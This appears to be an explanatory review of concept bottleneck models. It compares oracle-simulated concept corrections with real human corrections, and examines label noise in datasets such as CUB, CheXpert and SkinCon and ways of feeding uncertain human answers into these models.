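# Human corrections versus oracle corrections in concept-based models

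## How a person's correction enters a concept model, and what the oracle test assumes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first estimates concepts, which are features that people have names for, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the presence of a bone spur in an X-ray. It then predicts a label, such as the bird's species or the severity of arthritis, from those estimates alone. A person who sees that the model has a concept wrong can overwrite its value and get a new prediction, which is a large part of the practical case for these models.

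Most of the published evidence that corrections help comes from experiments without people. A program looks up the correct concept values in the dataset, puts them into the model and records how much the predictions improve. Whether a birdwatcher or a radiologist would improve them as much is a separate question, and depends on exactly how a correction enters the model.

### From photograph to species

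*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current name and notation. An input x, such as a photograph of a bird, goes into a concept detector g, which returns one value for each of k concepts. A label predictor f takes these values, ĉ = g(x), and outputs ŷ = f(g(x)). The hats mark predictions, while plain c and y are the values that the dataset records as true. Predicting through attributes was at least a decade old by then, but the paper introduced a simple recipe for turning almost any neural network into a CBM (resizing one layer to k units and training those units to match the concepts) and a systematic test of what happens when someone edits ĉ.

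Suppose the photograph shows a crow in glaring sunlight, and the detector puts the probability of "black wing" at 0.2. In the bird model of 2020, the label predictor is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values. If "black wing" has a weight of 3 in the crow's sum, it contributes 0.6. When a birder changes the 0.2 to a 1, the contribution rises to 3, and the crow may now have the highest score. The photograph, the other concept values and the weights don't change. Replacing one predicted concept value and recomputing the label in this way is called an intervention.

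The edit acts on the model, not on the world. Koh and colleagues point out that a concept need not cause the label for a correction to help. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, and giving the model the true value for swelling would still improve the predicted grade.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, defines an intervention as a mapping that takes the predicted concepts and the input and changes a subset of the concepts, no larger than a budget b, before they reach the label predictor. In the paper's example, a user corrects a model that wrongly detected dots on unmarked skin. But the definition doesn't restrict where the new values come from, so they could come from a lookup table, a tired student or an experienced dermatologist.

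How developers train f makes a difference to what overwriting does. Koh and colleagues compared three schemes:

- In independent training, they fitted g to predict the concepts from the images and, separately, fitted f to predict the label from the dataset's true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time.
- In sequential training, they fitted g first and then fitted f on the output of g, mistakes included.
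- In joint training, they fitted both parts at once, minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the model sacrifice concept accuracy for label accuracy.

An independently trained label predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it works well with corrections and less well with raw predictions. After sequential or joint training, the predictor works well with raw predictions and less well with corrections. Concept embedding models, a variant from 2022, represent each concept by a pair of learned vectors, one active and one inactive, instead of a single number. They are more accurate than plain CBMs, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) notes that they need extra regularization before interventions work well.

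Predicted concept values can also carry information about the label beyond what the concepts mean, which is known as leakage. For example, a jointly trained detector might output 0.83 for "black wing" on crows and 0.79 on ravens. A person would read both values as a black wing, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the species apart. If a birder then replaces 0.83 with 1, the concept value is correct, but the prediction may get worse because the label predictor has lost that extra information.

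Correct concept values can make a model less accurate. Galliamov and colleagues fed true concept values to several kinds of CBM and found that the accuracy of jointly trained models with continuous concept values dipped partway through the sequence of corrections, which they attributed to leakage. *SL-CBM* (2026) reports that true concept values also lowered the accuracy of two comparison models on bird photographs, and attributes this to the models not having learned the concepts faithfully. A poor result after a correction therefore does not always mean that the person correcting the model made a mistake.

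### The oracle test of 2020

Koh and colleagues had in mind a domain expert who checks the predicted concepts and corrects the wrong ones. To study this, they used an oracle, a program that can look up the true value of any concept for any test image.

Their medical test used 36,369 observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The model predicts ten concepts from a knee X-ray, which grade features such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing in different parts of the knee, and uses them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. To decide which concepts to correct first, the researchers replaced each concept on its own with its true value on a separate validation set, and ranked the ten by how much each replacement helped. They used the same ranking for every test X-ray, measuring the error after replacing the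 top concept, then the top two, and so on until all ten concepts held true values. Plotting error against the number of replaced concepts gives the intervention curve, which has been standard in CBM papers since.

The error here is root mean square error, which measures the typical distance between predicted and recorded grades and weights large misses heavily. Without corrections, it was 0.435 for the independent model and 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network without a concept loss. Replacing just two predicted concepts with their true values reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten concepts replaced, the independent model did best, although it had started slightly behind the sequential and joint models.

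When the researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint model, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the error. When they replaced the three-layer label predictor with a linear one, corrections helped less, even though accuracy before any correction was much the same. They could not say why. Neither label accuracy nor concept accuracy is therefore enough to predict how much a model will gain from being corrected.

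The second test used the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The model predicts 112 yes-or-no concepts, many of which describe one property (wing red, wing black, and so on). Koh and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer a whole group in a single query, just as a person could by naming the wing's colour. They queried the groups in random order. Before any correction, the independent model got 24.0% of species wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the ordinary network 17.5%. Corrections improved accuracy substantially, but only after several groups had been queried. The researchers suspected that many of the random queries were irrelevant to the photograph.

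In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes unbounded scores rather than probabilities, so an oracle's "yes" has no obvious numerical value. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They thought this workaround partly explained why corrections helped these models less than the independent one. A joint model that passed probabilities to f responded better to corrections but had a higher starting error (22.4%). The paper also describes two different interventions for body parts hidden from view. In the main text, the oracle leaves these concepts unchanged, but in the appendix it sets them to 0.

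The authors were hopeful about the X-ray results. Most of the concept values came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus, so they wrote that the curve "hints" that one radiologist working with the model might beat either alone. They added that showing this would take more careful human studies. They called the bird results "still optimistic" because the test assumes that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

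### What the oracle takes for granted about a person

Those caveats are fair, but they cover only part of what separates a lookup table from a person. The oracle test assumes that whoever supplies the corrections is:

- **Correct.** Every value that the oracle returns counts as true. This matters more than it might seem, because the bird detector was wrong on only about 3.4% of concept values to begin with, or roughly four out of 112 per photograph. A person who overwrote all of them and slipped on one answer in twenty would leave behind more wrong values than they found.
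- **Certain.** For a bird concept the oracle returns "present" or "absent". It has no way to express "probably", or "I can't tell from this angle".
- **Consistent.** The same question always gets the same answer. In the bird data this holds across a whole species, since the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values. Someone judging one photograph at a time would hardly reproduce that.
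- **Willing to answer.** The curve runs on until the oracle has supplied every concept, at no cost in time or patience. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), an experiment with live users, some participants who could edit concepts never did.
- **Uninfluenced by the model.** The oracle looks up its answer without regard to ĉ or ŷ. A person using the model has usually just seen both, and may go along with a confident wrong value or start doubting a correct one.
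- **Interested only in fixing errors.** In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts' edits split almost evenly between corrections of errors and other adjustments to the concepts.

The last assumption is that every edit is an attempt to make ĉ more accurate. Someone might deliberately make ĉ less accurate by switching "bone spur" off to find out how much the grade depends on it. That edit teaches them something about the model, but the usual intervention curve scores it as a mistake.

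Assuming that corrections are always right also obscures the importance of choosing which concepts to correct. When an oracle overwrites a concept the detector already had right, little changes because the new value agrees with the prediction. A fallible person can replace a correct prediction with a wrong one, so they also need skill in choosing which concepts to correct.

### Where corrections can come from, and what to score

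Between the oracle and a person at a screen lie two intermediate designs, and it is worth keeping all four apart.

The **oracle intervention** just described is the least realistic kind. A **simulated fallible intervener** is a program that supplies concept answers with a chosen error rate or level of uncertainty. It lets researchers vary correctness or certainty and repeat the test thousands of times. Its weakness is that researchers also choose what the errors look like. A program that flips answers at random will label a red belly blue as often as rufous, whereas people mostly confuse red with rufous.

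**Recorded human labels** are answers that people gave earlier, without using the model, and that researchers later feed to it. These answers include real human mistakes and hesitations. But because these people never saw a prediction, the model could not have influenced their answers, and nobody had to decide whether an edit was worth the effort. The 2020 X-ray test comes close to this design, since a single radiologist supplied most of the concept values. It counts as an oracle test because Koh and colleagues treated those readings as the truth.

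**Live human intervention** is the only design in which a person sees the model's concepts, changes some of them and sees the new prediction. All six assumptions can fail at once in this design, which makes it realistic but also makes a poor result hard to diagnose.

Experiments also differ in what they score. *Model accuracy after intervention* is how often the recomputed label is right, and any of the four designs can measure it. *Team accuracy* is how often the person's final decision is right when the model assists, so it can be measured only if a person makes a decision. The two scores can differ because a correction may fix the model's label while the person, who never trusted the model much, keeps a wrong answer. This could happen in practice, since participants in the expert study of *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* said they placed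 little weight on the model's predictions. The recomputed label can also be wrong and the person right to ignore it. If a radiologist signs the report, the patient's result depends on the radiologist's final decision, so team accuracy is the relevant score.

### "Human intervention" without a human

Even in papers from 2026, a section headed "human intervention" often does not describe anything near the realistic end of this range.

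*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with written captions. One model describes the image, with class names censored, and a text classifier predicts the label from the description. Under the heading "Faithfulness via Human Intervention", the paper reports a test on the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong in each dataset. For every test image in those classes, a program added the top-ranked phrase for the image's *true class* to the captions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on the birds, from 60.6% to 72.8% on a flower dataset and from 62.3% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100, a dataset of everyday objects.

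This oracle is more generous than the 2020 one, which skipped or blanked out parts of the bird that the photograph did not show. The procedure does not check whether the added phrase is true of the particular image. It needs only the right label, and a person who already had that label would not need the classifier. The result is decent evidence that the classifier responds sensibly to the phrases, which is what "faithfulness" in the heading means, but it is of little use for predicting what a user could achieve.

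*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also has a section called "Human Intervention". Its main experiment takes concept labels from an automatic object detector and raises the model's value for every concept marked as present. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels so that they no longer matched the concepts. Accuracy fell to 81.08% on ImageNet and 53.54% on CUB, so the gain depends on editing the right concepts.

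On the bird images, the edits corrected 60.67% of the errors but also spoiled 9.92% of the predictions that had been right, a kind of figure many papers leave out. For the training images, the detector searched only for concepts listed under the image's true class. It is unclear whether the test labels were made the same way, but if they were, every edit leaked information about the true class. In the paper's separate human study, participants rated explanations and corrected nothing. The one "expert-guided" edit is a worked example, in which setting the concept "a sign that says barbershop" to zero removes a mistaken prediction of "barbershop".

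Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, say more openly that they "simulate a human-in-the-loop correction scenario". Their model arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that suppressing "animal" also suppresses "dog". The strategy they call a "manual oracle" picks a concept that contributed strongly to a wrong prediction and is absent according to the ground truth, then gradually suppresses it. It flipped 19% more samples to the correct class than the same procedure on a comparison model without the hierarchy. But they ran the test only on misclassified images, so no edit could spoil a correct prediction. A real user does not know in advance which predictions are wrong.

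Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, ran a similar test on cancer images and called it an "oracle concept-correction setting". They replaced every wrong concept prediction with its true label and measured the change in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant case above a benign one. AUC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses, from 0.767 to 0.801 for breast calcifications and from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules. Even with perfect corrections, the gain for breast masses was less than a tenth of the gain for lung nodules. They list as a limitation that the test assumes prior knowledge of which concept predictions are wrong, and they leave trials with clinicians to future work.

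## Where the "true" concept labels come from

A person or a program produced every label that the oracle looks up, often years earlier and for another purpose, and any of these labels could be wrong. The makers of the bird, chest X-ray and skin datasets produced their labels in very different ways, so a "corrected" concept means something different in each.

### Birds: one worker per answer

CUB was released in 2011 as a benchmark for telling similar bird species apart, nine years before Koh and colleagues used it. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe taking photographs from Flickr and a list of attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The list has 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered one question per group for the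 photographs. They also rated how sure they were of an answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and could mark a part of the bird as not visible.

According to its README file, *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* contains a yes or no for each photograph and attribute, along with the worker's certainty and the seconds spent. The whole dataset has about 3.7 million of these yes-or-no values. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) divides the time spent on each question among its options and gets an average of about 0.7 seconds per attribute.

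Wah and colleagues had five workers per photograph locate 15 body parts, including the beak and tail, and took the median position of each. Each answer about what those parts looked like came from a single worker who was not a birding expert, Koh and colleagues note. Wah and colleagues warned that attributes were open to "a larger degree of annotation error and user subjectivity" than species names. *Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop*, from the year before, had already allowed for imperfect answers in a visual version of the game of 20 questions, in which a program asks a user about simple attributes.

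### The vote by species

Koh and colleagues found the raw answers too noisy and cleaned them up in two steps, which much later work has copied. First, they took a majority vote within each species. For example, if workers saw black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow got the value 1 for "black wing"; otherwise, every crow got 0. Then they dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, because the model would see too few positive examples to learn it. This left the 112 concepts used in the oracle test.

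The vote removes a lot of careless answers. It also treats a species with black wings in 51% of its photographs exactly like one with black wings in 99%, and "guessing" and "probably" leave no trace in the resulting ones and zeros. (Some later experiments go back to the certainty marks and feed them to the model.)

The resulting table has 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, one per concept. To look up a concept for a test photograph, the oracle needs the species label, and it needs the photograph only to check which parts are visible. The species is also what the model is supposed to predict, so each corrected concept is derived from the right answer, and enough of them together identify the bird. Shin and colleagues found that replacing all the concepts reduced the error on CUB to 0%. A birder could match that performance by identifying the species and then copying its concepts from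 a field guide. Shin and colleagues object that the majority values are not available when someone uses the model.

### A black tern with white underparts

Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but Shin and colleagues point out that a minority have white ones. Suppose a test photograph shows one of this minority, with a post hiding its tail.

| Concept | A careful viewer's answer | The oracle's answer |
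|---|---|---|
| Black underparts | No | Yes |
| White underparts | Yes | No |
| Tail colour | Can't tell | No answer, or "no" to every colour, depending on the rule for hidden parts |

The oracle's value for the underparts matches the species but not the photograph. The label predictor was trained on the same species-level values, so the incorrect value helps it identify the species. Shin and colleagues found that the model also tended to predict black underparts for the white-bellied birds, and that this mistake led to the correct species. An intervention reduced the error on these birds only when it changed the value to black. A birder who accurately reported white underparts could therefore push the model towards the wrong species.

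They worry about applying the same procedure to people. In their hypothetical, a model predicts occupation from photographs, with race as one of the concepts, and most physicians in the data are white. After a majority vote, the model would recognise an Asian physician as a physician only if it recorded them as white. They admit that the case "might be somewhat exaggerated", but the mechanism is the same as with the terns.

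The hidden tail raises a different problem. Of the two rules that Koh and colleagues describe, leaving the model's value alone is fairly harmless, but setting every tail colour to 0 amounts to claiming that the tail has no colour. In the linear model from the crow example, "black wing" had a weight of 3, so setting it to 0 because the wing was out of view would lower the crow's score by three points.

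Shin and colleagues measured the damage from setting hidden concepts to 0 on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, so perfect corrections should have changed nothing. The error rose with the number of interventions, to more than seven times the error without any. A person has an advantage over the program here, because someone who can't see the tail will probably leave its concepts alone. Zeroing therefore makes corrections look less useful than they would be with answers based on each photograph, while the vote makes them look more useful.

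### The birds without the vote

Shin and colleagues also trained a model on the original answers for each photograph. To help it perform well, they used a larger label predictor and searched again for good training settings. Corrections now made the model worse. The error did not fall at all when they corrected concepts at random or started with those the model was least sure about. They also tried having the program correct the concept with the largest error first, an ordering no user could follow. The error then fell less than it had with the vote, and started to rise after about ten corrections.

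This result casts doubt on the claim that people can improve a bird model by describing what they see. The workers' answers may be too unreliable, or birds of one species may really differ too much, and CUB data can't show which. Shin and colleagues tested the second explanation on artificial data, where they could vary the concepts within a class and generate inputs to match. More variation raised the error both before and after corrections, so some of the problem would remain even with accurate labels. The bird model was also trained on the unvoted answers. A model trained on cleaner labels might cope better with one person's answers, and the next sections describe experiments on this.

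### Chest X-rays: a program reads the report

The training labels in CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, come from radiologists' reports. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that applies rules to the summary of each report to find 14 observations, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. The program labels each observation positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it.

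The rules have to account for how radiologists write. The word "exclude" would normally signal a negative, so a separate stage first catches phrases such as "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and marks them as uncertain. "Heart size is stable" also counts as uncertain because a reader can't tell from it whether the heart is enlarged, though the radiologist may have had no doubts.

Irvin and colleagues compared the program's labels with those of two radiologists, who labelled 1,000 reports and settled disagreements by discussion. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases the program finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The program scored 0.969 for detecting that a report mentions an observation, 0.952 for negative mentions and 0.848 for uncertain mentions, but only 0.286 for uncertain mentions of lung opacity.

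Uncertainty is common in these reports. For pneumonia, 8.3% of the studies are labeled "uncertain" and 2.4% "positive". For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the figures are 12.8% and 6.8%. The published percentages of positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to 100% for every observation, so the table apparently counts blanks as negatives. A radiologist may leave out a finding because it is absent or because it was irrelevant to the reason for the scan.

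Anyone who uses these labels for an oracle has to turn "uncertain" into a number, with no obvious choice. Irvin and colleagues trained some image classifiers with every "uncertain" changed to "yes" and others with every one changed to "no". Using "yes" gave a higher AUC for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), at 0.858 against 0.811, while using "no" gave a higher AUC for consolidation, at 0.932 against 0.899. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that radiologists hedge for different reasons about different findings.

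For the 200 validation studies, three radiologists looked at the X-rays themselves and chose among "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and "absent". Irvin and colleagues converted the first two to "yes" and the last two to "no", then took a majority vote. If two radiologists answered "uncertain likely" and the third "absent", the recorded label is "yes", even though none of them chose "present".

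### Skin: one dermatologist looks at the photograph

SkinCon looks like the best case of the three, because a dermatologist labelled each photograph for signs that have standard names in dermatology. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) report that two dermatologists chose 48 concepts, such as "plaque" and "ulcer", and that one dermatologist with six years of experience then marked which were present in each photograph. The main set has 3,230 photographs. Concept values were not set by a vote for each disease, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have different values.

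Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels twice. In the first check, a second dermatologist reviewed the existing marks on 323 photographs and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082, or 97.6%. The interface showed only the concepts that the first dermatologist had marked, so this check could not reveal signs that the first had missed. In the second check, two dermatologists labelled up to 956 photographs from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time.

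The 94% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because most concepts are absent from most photographs. The first check implies a little over three marked concepts per photograph. If the 94% covers all 48 yes-or-no values, the dermatologists disagreed on nearly three values per photograph, almost as many as the first dermatologist had marked as present. Two people who each marked about as many concepts as the first dermatologist, but never agreed that any concept was present, would still match on about 86% of the values.

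Some of the disagreement is probably systematic. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared SkinCon labels on light and dark skin within the same disease. The odds of a "present" label for erythema (redness of the skin) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. If the dermatologist had marked redness in half of the light-skin photographs of some disease, that ratio would give about 15% of the dark-skin ones. Two pigment changes had higher odds of a "present" label on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Papules and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

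Li and colleagues think the most likely reason is that redness is harder to see on dark skin, at least in photographs. They checked this against a separate set of captions that dermatologists had reviewed. Of 643 photographs labeled in SkinCon as free of erythema (redness), 188 (29%) had a caption that mentioned redness. But they had too few photographs to tell whether this happened more often on dark skin, and some caption writers may have mentioned redness because the disease they had diagnosed usually causes it.

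A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema, without being given the patients' skin type. If a dermatologist notices faint redness on dark skin that the original labeller missed and switches "erythema" on, the score counts this good correction as an error, because the model and the oracle both mark erythema as absent. Software for finding label errors might not help. Three such methods were worse at finding the possible omissions than a baseline that used only how often each disease comes with a redness label.

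### The other datasets

*Measuring What Matters* reviewed 123 papers on concept models published since 2020 and audited the ten datasets those papers used most. CUB appears in 72 of the papers. In the audit, labels are noisy if they contain annotators' errors or uncertainty, and missing if the dataset does not record the value. A dash means the audit did not flag the problem.

| Dataset | Papers | Noisy | Missing | Subjective |
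|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AwA2 (animals) | 22 | Yes | Yes | – |
| CelebA (faces) | 21 | Yes | – | Yes |
| SkinCon (skin disease) | 15 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Derm7pt (melanoma) | 10 | – | – | Yes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OAI (knee X-rays) | 6 | Could not check | Yes | – |
| PH2 (melanoma) | 4 | – | – | Yes |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
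| DTD (textures) | 4 | – | – | Yes |

Each of the ten has at least one of the three problems, and a dash does not rule a problem out. SkinCon has a dash for missing labels, but an unticked box in its data can mean either that the dermatologist looked for the sign and did not find it or that they overlooked it.

Some of the "true" concept labels for the knee X-rays were originally missing values. The Osteoarthritis Initiative assessed joint space narrowing in everyone, but it assessed bone spurs and the other features only in participants whose X-rays met a standard threshold for osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some visit. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and set these features to zero. The oracle therefore labels bone spurs as absent in knees that no radiologist had been asked to grade for them. This assumption is reasonable for healthy joints, but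 it made most X-rays with the two lowest severity grades impossible to tell apart by their concepts, so Koh and colleagues had to merge the two grades.

Two radiologists graded the overall severity of each knee, and a third settled the more serious disagreements. Only one radiologist graded the bone spurs. That may be why the audit could not check the noise in this dataset, since a single reading doesn't show how often a second radiologist would have disagreed.

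### When two careful people disagree

Two equally skilled dermatologists might label the same photographs and disagree on 6% of the values. If the first one's labels become the dataset's "true" labels, her error rate as an intervener is 0% by definition, and her colleague's is 6%. Using the second one's labels instead would reverse these rates. In the first case, the detector also learns from the first dermatologist's labels, including her habits in borderline cases, so it may even appear more accurate than the colleague correcting it.

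A third reader can settle some disagreements. If one radiologist overlooks a bone spur and another points it out, they will probably agree, and recording their consensus improves the dataset. Clearer instructions also help. Li and colleagues recommend that annotation guidelines describe how redness looks on dark skin, where it often appears violet or dusky.

Other disagreements have no right answer. Suppose that 60% of careful viewers would call a bird's belly red and 40% would call it rufous. A majority vote records "red", and the other 40% are then marked wrong, however closely they look. Adding more annotators would only measure the split more precisely. A yes-or-no oracle cannot represent this split, so any test that uses it will count some reasonable answers as human error.

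## What happens when the person gives a probability instead of yes or no

Suppose the birder looking at the sunlit crow says there is a 70% chance that the wing is black. The obvious way to use this answer is to overwrite the detector's value with 0.7 instead of 1. Researchers call the stated probability that a concept is present a soft label. The software accepts soft labels because the detector also produces numbers between 0 and 1.

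How the label predictor handles 0.7 depends on the values it was trained on. In independent training, those are only 0s and 1s. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing, and notes that sequential training avoids it because the label predictor learns from the detector's own in-between values. This only partly solves the problem for a person's answers, because leakage may have taught the label predictor to treat 0.7 as a sign of a raven, which is not what a birder means by "70%". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, discuss how training on the detector's probabilities makes the model harder to correct.

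### Feeding in, averaging and rounding

A small example shows how much can go wrong. Take a label predictor with two concepts:

f(c₁, c₂) = sigmoid(10(c₁ + c₂) − 15)

The sigmoid function maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, with 0 becoming 0.5. If both concepts are present, the sum inside the sigmoid is 5 and f gives the label a probability of 0.993. If only one is present, the sum is −5 and the probability is 0.007, so the label more or less requires both concepts. In this example, a person is certain of the first concept and 70% sure of the second.

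*Feeding in* the probability means putting 0.7 where a 0 or 1 would normally go. The sum is then 10 × 1.7 − 15 = 2, and f gives about 0.88.

*Averaging* means computing the prediction for each possible value of the concept, then taking the average weighted by the probability the person gives each value. Here that is 0.7 × 0.993 + 0.3 × 0.007, or about 0.70. Averaging therefore computes E[f(c)], the average of the predictions, whereas feeding the probability in computes f(E[c]), the prediction for the average concept value.

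By the rules of probability, 0.70 is the correct answer if the concept is either present or absent, f is right in both cases, the person's 70% is sound, and nothing else about the photograph bears on the label. The 0.88 depends on the shape of f between 0 and 1, where an independently trained label predictor had no training examples.

| Person's probability for the second concept | Feeding in | Averaging |
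|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

In this example, feeding in the probability overstates the person's confidence, whether they lean towards "yes" or "no". That result depends on the numbers chosen. With −18 in place of −15, the same answer of 0.7 gives 0.27 when fed in and 0.62 when averaged, so feeding it in makes the model lean towards "no" even though the person leaned towards "yes".

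Some models permit neither method. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes "soft" CBMs, whose label predictor accepts probabilities, from "hard" ones, whose predictor accepts only 0s and 1s. A hard model would have to round the person's 0.7 up to 1, which gives 0.993 in the example and discards the person's uncertainty.

If f is linear, feeding the person's probability into f gives the same result as averaging f's outputs for yes and no, weighted by that probability. In the 2020 bird model, a black wing added 3 points to the crow's score, so a 70% probability of a black wing adds 2.1 points with either method. The methods give different results once the model turns scores into probabilities, because that step isn't linear.

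Concept embedding models have the same problem in a less obvious form. *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) explains that the model multiplies a concept's "present" vector by its probability p and its "absent" vector by 1 − p, then adds them. An answer of 0.7 therefore produces a vector 70% of the way from "absent" to "present". During training, the program sometimes swaps in the true concept values, so the label predictor trains more on the two pure vectors than on blends.

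Averaging over every combination becomes impractical as the number of uncertain concepts grows. Ten uncertain concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, and the 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³, so in practice a program has to draw a random sample of combinations. It also has to account for how the answers depend on each other. Someone who is 70% sure that a belly is red, and otherwise thinks it is rufous, gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A program that draws the two colours independently will make the belly both red and rufous in 21% of the samples and neither in another 21%.

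An answer of 0.7 may also express degree instead of probability. A birder asked whether a wing is black might say 0.7 because they are quite certain it is dark grey. There is then no unknown yes or no to average over, and a label predictor could only handle the answer well if it had learned from concept labels that expressed degree in the same way.

### Ten digits and a dial for doubt

In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) directly studied what happens when the user of a concept model is unsure, and to their knowledge they were the first to do so. They fed in the person's probability in place of the model's and recomputed the label. The drops in accuracy they found therefore don't show how accurate the labels would have been if the same answers had been used with averaging.

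They began by simulating fallible interveners on UMNIST, a dataset they built for this purpose from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each example has ten images, each a 0 or a 1. There is one concept per image, whether it is a 1, and the label is the number of 1s.

A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, controls the uncertainty. The program draws each concept value at random, between 1 − δ and 1 for an image of a 1 and between 0 and δ for an image of a 0. It also blends each image with a digit of the other kind in the same proportion, so an image with a value of 0.7 is 70% a 1 and 30% a 0. The label does not change.

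At δ = 0.5, the simulated person gives every 1 a value above 0.5 and every 0 a value below it, so rounding the answers would recover every digit. Raising δ to this point makes the answers less confident but not wrong. The person is still very badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the statements prove right. When the person says 0.7, for example, the digit is always a 1. Above δ = 0.5, the two ranges overlap and some answers lean the wrong way, including one in six at δ = 0.6. At δ = 1, the answers are random numbers.

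Collins and colleagues first tested models trained on labels that expressed no uncertainty, correcting concepts in random order. Both CBMs and concept embedding models lost much of the benefit of corrections, even at low levels of uncertainty. The drop was especially sharp for concept embedding models at δ = 0.6. This is just past the point where the simulated answers start to be wrong, but the experiment was not designed to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of wrong answers.

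At lower settings, wrong answers can't be the explanation. At δ = 0.5, the values for ten 1s will average about 0.75, so a label predictor that simply added up its inputs would get about 7.5 instead of 10. Averaging over possible digits would not fix this, because that method treats 0.75 as a true probability and so also predicts seven or eight 1s. The label predictor would have to learn that this particular intervener's 0.75 means "yes".

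Raising δ softens the answers, but it also makes the blended test images harder for the detector, so some of the drop has nothing to do with the intervener. In a CBM this effect disappears once all ten concepts have new values, because the label predictor has no other input. In a concept embedding model some of the effect remains, because the two vectors for each concept still come from the blended image.

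In a second version of the test, the models were trained with labels for only half of the concepts. Uncertainty again hurt both kinds of model, but in the CBM, corrections lowered accuracy, and less certain answers lowered it further. To get this CBM to a reasonable accuracy, Collins and colleagues had cut the weight on the concept loss to a tenth of its earlier value. Koh and colleagues had seen corrections make predictions worse after a similar change in 2020, so leakage is probably the cause. Collins and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models are relatively safer when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice.

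### Practice with soft labels helps, up to a point

If the problem comes from values that were missing from the label predictor's training data, training on such values should help. Collins and colleagues trained concept embedding models at different settings of δ and tested each model at every setting, after replacing five of the ten concepts. When the test setting was 0.4 or 0.6, models trained at 0.2 or 0.4 did better than models trained on labels with no uncertainty. The training and test settings did not have to match, which is encouraging because developers cannot know in advance how uncertain users will be.

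Making the training labels too soft did harm, and Collins and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" for softness. This may be because of how the data were constructed. At δ = 0.8, any value from 0.2 to 0.8 could belong to either digit, so the model learns very little from most of the concept labels.

Some of the improvement may also come from training on images of blended digits, which the model sees when δ is above 0. In this test, the detector still had to identify five blended digits without human help. The result is good evidence that this kind of training makes the whole model more robust, but weaker evidence that the label predictor has learned to interpret a person's uncertainty.

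The second simulated test used CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The task was to predict "No Finding" from the other 13 observations. Collins and colleagues set "uncertain" labels to 0.5 and unmentioned findings to 0, then softened the values with δ as before, so the simulated radiologist's answers were softened copies of the program's labels. They held out a tenth of the training data for testing because CheXpert's official test labels have no "uncertain" category. Much as with the digits, softer answers made corrections less useful, and training with some uncertainty recovered part of the benefit.

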